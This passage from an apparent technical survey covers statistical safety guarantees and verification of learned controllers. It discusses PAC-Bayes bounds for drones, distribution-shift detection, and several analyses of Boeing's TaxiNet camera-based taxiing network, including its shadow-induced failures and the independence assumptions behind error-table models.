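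The result agrees with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, since 18 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. The guarantee also applies only to simulated flights, and its formula does not account for the reality gap. The drone had no obstacle sensor. Instead, a motion-tracking system located the drone and the cylinders, and a computer on the ground calculated what a sensor with 40 rays would have measured, which made the flights easier than flying with a real sensor. The policies were 100 versions of a formula that turns the drone away from nearby obstacles, not neural networks.

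### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The guarantee no longer applies if the drone's surroundings change, for instance if the gaps narrow or the wind picks up. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the guaranteed limit on expected cost to detect such changes. If a drone with a limit of 0.2 starts averaging 0.7, its surroundings have probably changed.

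They trained a neural policy for the Parrot Swing, using 10,000 simulated fields for the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior. The cost was 1 for touching an obstacle and fell to 0 at a set distance from it, which was 30 cm in the real flights. A drone that flies each new field only once can't average over many networks, so they drew one network from the posterior and kept it. Guaranteeing a single network requires a larger penalty, at least 3.3 percentage points with 10,000 fields at 99% confidence, compared with at least 2.2 for the average over the posterior.

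Let U be this limit and C′ the average cost of n new flights. One version of the detector raises an alarm if

C′ − U > √( ln(1/κ′) / 2n )

The probability of a false alarm is at most κ + κ′, where κ is the chance that the limit U is wrong. With κ = 0.01 and κ′ = 0.04, this bound is 5%. For ten flights, the average cost must then exceed U by 0.40 before the detector raises an alarm.

The researchers made ten real flights in each setting. The detector raised no alarm in easier fields or in ordinary fields without wind, but it did raise one when a fan produced wind of about 5 metres per second. The policy's depth images don't show wind, so a detector that uses only the network's output could not have detected it. Such detectors can also raise alarms over harmless changes. In simulated fields with four obstacles, where the drone did about as well as in training, two of them flagged 100% and 98.6%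 of the test sets, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%.

Keeping false alarms this rare makes the detector miss fairly large changes. It raised no alarm in real fields with narrower gaps, although the reported values imply an average cost about 0.29 above the limit. Twenty flights with the same average would have been enough to trigger one.

A drone may also have to crash several times before the alarm sounds. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting how badly a flight will go instead. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes a step toward this with a system that can give warnings during the flight. The researchers tested it on a neural policy that steers a quadcopter through a gate using camera images.

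Designers can also allow in advance for a change in the obstacles. For another version of the ground robot, Majumdar and colleagues calculated a limit on the collision rate that holds for every distribution of obstacle sizes within a certain KL divergence of the training distribution. With 5,000 fields, allowing for such shifts raised the limit from 7.0% to 19.7%, though they measured a rate of only 8.2% with larger obstacles. Designers must know beforehand how far conditions might shift, which is hard for real weather or buildings.

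### Wind and sensor noise

Few studies test a learned drone controller in random wind or with noisy sensors, against a pass-or-fail requirement and with a stated confidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) includes a drone test that meets these criteria, except that its controllers are hand-designed. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) computes a policy from sampled gusts and, like PAC-Bayes, derives a guarantee from the same data. Its drone must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, and the guaranteed success rate holds with 99.2% confidence, but it models the drone as a point that accelerates on command.

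*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) has a learned racing policy and a clear requirement, but the uncertainty comes from another drone rather than from the weather. The policy must overtake an opponent safely and reach a gate first, while the opponent's acceleration varies by up to 2 metres per second squared. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs from each start state and calculated a Wilson interval at 99.5% confidence. For a success rate near one half, that interval extends about 2.2 percentage points each way. (The Wilson interval is a good approximation but not sound in the strict sense.)

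Studies of wind more often measure how accurately the drone flies. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) compares a learned controller with a conventional one in 225 simulated flights with horizontal wind and 144 with vertical wind. Both controllers flew in the same wind with the same sensor noise, so neither had easier conditions. The 95% interval is for the reduction in average tracking error, so an engineer can use it to decide which controller follows a path more closely, but not to estimate how often either one would crash. The tests also used a fixed grid of paths, wind speeds and turbulence levels, with three random seeds each, so the average depends on how common each condition is in that grid.

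*Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) offers the clearest design advice. Huang trained hovering policies in five simulated wind conditions, from still air to a detailed simulation of the atmosphere, and tested each policy in all five. Policies trained with simple random gusts ranked first in every test, although the differences were small. The drones were limited by how much force they could exert against the wind, so a more realistic wind simulation would not have been worth the effort for this task.

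Sensor noise can affect the safety guarantee as well as the flight. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a learned policy to guide a planner, which repeatedly calculates during flight an upper limit on the probability of breaking a safety rule. The researchers flew a real drone in ten randomly chosen obstacle fields. During one flight, false readings from the depth camera made this limit jump.

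Tests on real drones still involve few flights. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a learned policy flew through three indoor obstacle courses and reached the goal in five of five, five of six and four of six flights. Even five successes in five flights are compatible with a true success rate of 48%. If we treat all 17 flights as one random sample, the 95% interval for the success rate is 57% to 96%.

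## Taxiing an aircraft by camera

Boeing has built an experimental system that uses a camera on the right wing to steer a taxiing aircraft along the painted centreline. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance to the left or right of the centreline) and heading error (its angle to the centreline) from each image. A simple hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command.

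Two research teams that included Boeing engineers checked TaxiNet in different ways. One simulated thousands of complete drives and retrained the network. The other replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates and calculated the probability of failure without simulating any images.

### Four thousand simulated drives

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used the flight simulator X-Plane, which renders the camera images and simulates the aircraft's motion. A toolkit called VerifAI chose the conditions for each run and recorded the result. The researchers described the possible conditions in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes:

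- The time of day is anywhere between 6 am and 6 pm, with equal probability.
- With probability two thirds there is no rain, and any of six cloud types is equally likely. Otherwise it rains, and only cloud types that go with rain are possible.
- The aircraft starts up to 2,000 metres along the runway, up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction.

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but many runs started further away than that. The researchers therefore used a weaker specification, written in temporal logic:

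◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the size of the cross-track error. The diamond means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds", and the square means "always from then on". So the aircraft must get within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ends.

The team simulated just over 4,000 runs, or about 33 hours of taxiing. Only 55.2% of the runs met the specification, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

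### Tracking down a shadow

VerifAI also recorded a robustness value for every run, and the researchers plotted it against each condition. The plots clearly showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and that it veered far off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. That stretch contains 7.5% of the possible starting points, so it could account for most of the runs that left the runway.

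The afternoon failures were harder to explain. Between 2 and 3 pm, TaxiNet did poorly under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see, and better under dark clouds. TaxiNet did very well at noon, so brightness was not the problem. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

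To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran this test in X-Plane with and without shadows, a comparison that would be impossible on a real runway. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

The researchers also repeated the failed runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The controller then met the specification every time, so the failures came from the network's errors.

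### What retraining achieved

The team used the same Scenic program to generate as many new training images as the original network had been trained on. They trained one new network on images with randomly drawn conditions and another on images whose conditions were spread more evenly over the possible range using a Halton sequence. For a third, they took half of the images from the stretch around the intersection and another 35% from the first 400 metres, where the earlier networks also had difficulty.

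Fremont and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The intervals below assume 4,000 runs for each network:

| Network | Met the specification | 95% interval | Left the runway | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 54–57% | 9.1% | 8.2–10.0% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 81–83% | 3.9% | 3.3–4.5% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 82–84% | 0.6% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Extra images of difficult stretches | 86% | 85–87% | 0.5% | 0.3–0.8% |

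Sampling error can't explain the main improvement, from 55.2% to 82%, which is a gain of 27 percentage points with a 95% interval of 25 to 29. The differences between 82% and 83% and between 0.6% and 0.5% (about 24 runs against 20) could easily be chance. The increase from 83% to 86% is larger than sampling error, but the intervals apply only to these particular networks. The team doesn't report training several networks with each method, so repeating the training might rank the methods differently.

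The retrained networks also had an advantage in this test, because their training images came from the same Scenic program as the test runs. As in the Racetrack evaluation stages, using new runs protects against good results that come from chance. But these runs all used the same runway in the same simulator, so they give no evidence about how the networks would perform at another airport.

The network with the best average rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line there, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway. Concentrating on failures could even lower a network's score. The researchers used 20% more images to further train the network trained on random conditions, which had scored 82%. Its score rose to 85% with more images of the general kind, but fell to 73% with images of the intersection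 alone.

They acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system and describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided rendering images during the analysis. They ran a version of TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it confused one situation with another. For the heading, they used three categories, each about 23 degrees wide:

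| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centreline, in five bands each 3.2 metres wide. The two tables replace the camera and the network. Combined with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion, they form a Markov chain with 15 ordinary states and some error states.

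When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, TaxiNet gets the distance right with probability 84.2% and the heading right with probability 67.5%. The chain treats these as independent, so both are right with probability 56.8%, and the aircraft goes straight. It also goes straight in another 4.5% of cases because two errors cancel out, for example when the controller receives "right of the line" and "pointing left". Altogether, the aircraft goes straight with probability 61%, turns right with probability 27% and turns left with probability 12%. After a wrong turn, it is in the next band at an angle, and the next estimates determine whether it recovers.

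The specifications require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. PRISM, a tool for exhaustive analysis of probabilistic models, calculated the probability of violating each specification. One of the longest analyses took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the chain doesn't depend on the size of the network.

The team also tested a runtime guard, which rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. They built it by using a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of neuron activity that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a new image produces such a pattern, the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row the system stops. The guard accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images. The average heading error was 6.39 degrees on the accepted images, compared with 7.86 degrees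 on the full set.

Păsăreanu and colleagues show the failure probabilities only as curves, but the chains they publish give these values for an aircraft that starts on the line and pointing straight:

| Moves | Leaves the taxiway, no guard | With guard | Turns too far, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

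The guard reduces both risks. These numbers are more useful for comparing designs, and they are not failure rates for a real aircraft, because the chain has no speed or fixed time step and a single move can shift the aircraft a whole band sideways.

An exhaustive calculation is also only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The 67.5% figure comes from 7,035 images and has a 95% interval of about one percentage point each way. For an aircraft far to the left, TaxiNet chose the correct band in 25% of only 398 images, with an interval from 21% to 30%.

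The team used a tool called FACT to combine this uncertainty into a confidence interval for the final probability. Computing the interval was much harder than computing the probability itself, and FACT could not finish any case longer than three moves within two hours. To get that far, the researchers left out every type of error they had not observed. For example, none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left produced the estimate "right", but that only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.14%. In a smaller test, including such errors hardly changed the interval.

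### When the same error keeps coming back

The chain draws a new error at every step, independently of earlier errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The shadow that Fremont and colleagues found violates this assumption, because a shadow in one image will still be there in the next.

As with icy patches on the Racetrack, errors may not be independent. Suppose a network misjudges the heading in 10% of images, and four such errors in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, this happens in only one of 10,000 sequences of four images. But if a shadow causes them by misleading the network throughout 10% of drives, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in 10% of drives.

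The runtime guard depends on the same assumption. It rejects 17.9% of images, so if rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about one in 30 million. But if the guard rejects an image because of a shadow, it will probably reject the next one for the same reason. The system could then stop far more often than calculated.

Driving simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support the concern. A car followed another vehicle that its sensors sometimes missed. Once the sensors detected the vehicle about 75% of the time, detecting it more often did not further reduce collisions. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

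Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested the assumption on TaxiNet itself. They split the images into bright and dark and made a separate error table for each. TaxiNet estimated the heading category correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the probability of an error state within 40 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight:

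| Lighting | Probability of an error state |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row is for the original method, which uses a single table. It doesn't show that TaxiNet is 18 times as likely to fail in the dark as in bright light. An airport would need to know this before deciding when to allow the system.

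The average is less misleading. Judging by the accuracy figures, about 57% of the images were dark. If 57% of drives were dark from start to finish and the rest bright, the average failure probability would be about 33%, close to the 30.7% from redrawing the light at every step. The two figures are probably close because two effects cancel. Several errors in a row do more harm than scattered ones, but a dark drive can fail only once, however many errors it contains. When failures are rare, the second effect almost vanishes, and the independence assumption can make a system look much safer than it is.

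Splitting the images by brightness doesn't solve the shadow problem, because the shadow appears in bright conditions and the errors within the bright table are still independent from one step to the next. Engineers would need a separate table for every lasting condition that matters, so they would have to know about the shadow already. The X-Plane runs didn't need the independence assumption, because the simulator kept the same sun and shadow for the whole 30 seconds.

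Watson and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the chance of failure that holds for any order of bright and dark periods. If the aircraft starts from a suitable position, each period of 20 steps has at most a 30.6% chance of failure, so the total chance is at most 52% over two periods and 84% over five. The limit is valid but too high to be of much practical use.

### Allowing for the worst case

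Other recent methods allow for uncertainty in the error rates. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for every entry in the error table and use the union bound to cover all entries at once. Their program runs alongside the controller and blocks any action that it can't show to be safe enough for every error rate in those intervals. The guarantee holds even if the true rates change from step to step, as long as they stay within the intervals. A shadow that makes the network wrong almost every time would push them outside and void the guarantee. They tested the program on four cases, including TaxiNet, but the version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

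Error rates can also vary within one entry of the table. In TaxiNet's centre band, the aircraft may be on the line or 1.6 metres to the side, and the network may be more reliable at one position than at the other. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, add an extra margin to account for this variation. In their test with a simulated braking car, intervals without that margin missed the true safety probability unless the bands were very narrow.

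A table of error rates measured at one airport may be wrong at another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use new data to calculate the probability that the error rates in a new environment still fall within the intervals estimated in the original one. They tested this method on a car climbing out of a valley, not on an aircraft.

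An analysis that assumes the worst case can cover a persistent shadow more easily than one that assumes independent errors. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a small network to generate camera images from the aircraft's position and physical conditions such as lighting. Their analysis lets those conditions take any value in a given range at every step, so it includes the case in which the same bad light lasts for the whole drive. For taxiing, they have compared the generated images only with simulated camera images. They ran the safety analysis on an emergency braking system instead.

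*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) also considers the worst case, using limits on the network's errors based on images from X-Plane. It uses the results to improve the controller instead of the network. A controller that reacts too strongly to the estimated distance can steer the aircraft off the runway when that estimate is wrong. One that reacts too strongly to the estimated heading can let the aircraft drift off while the estimates indicate that it is aligned. Fremont and colleagues had concluded that TaxiNet's controller was not at fault because it worked with perfect estimates, but a different controller might have handled imperfect estimates better.
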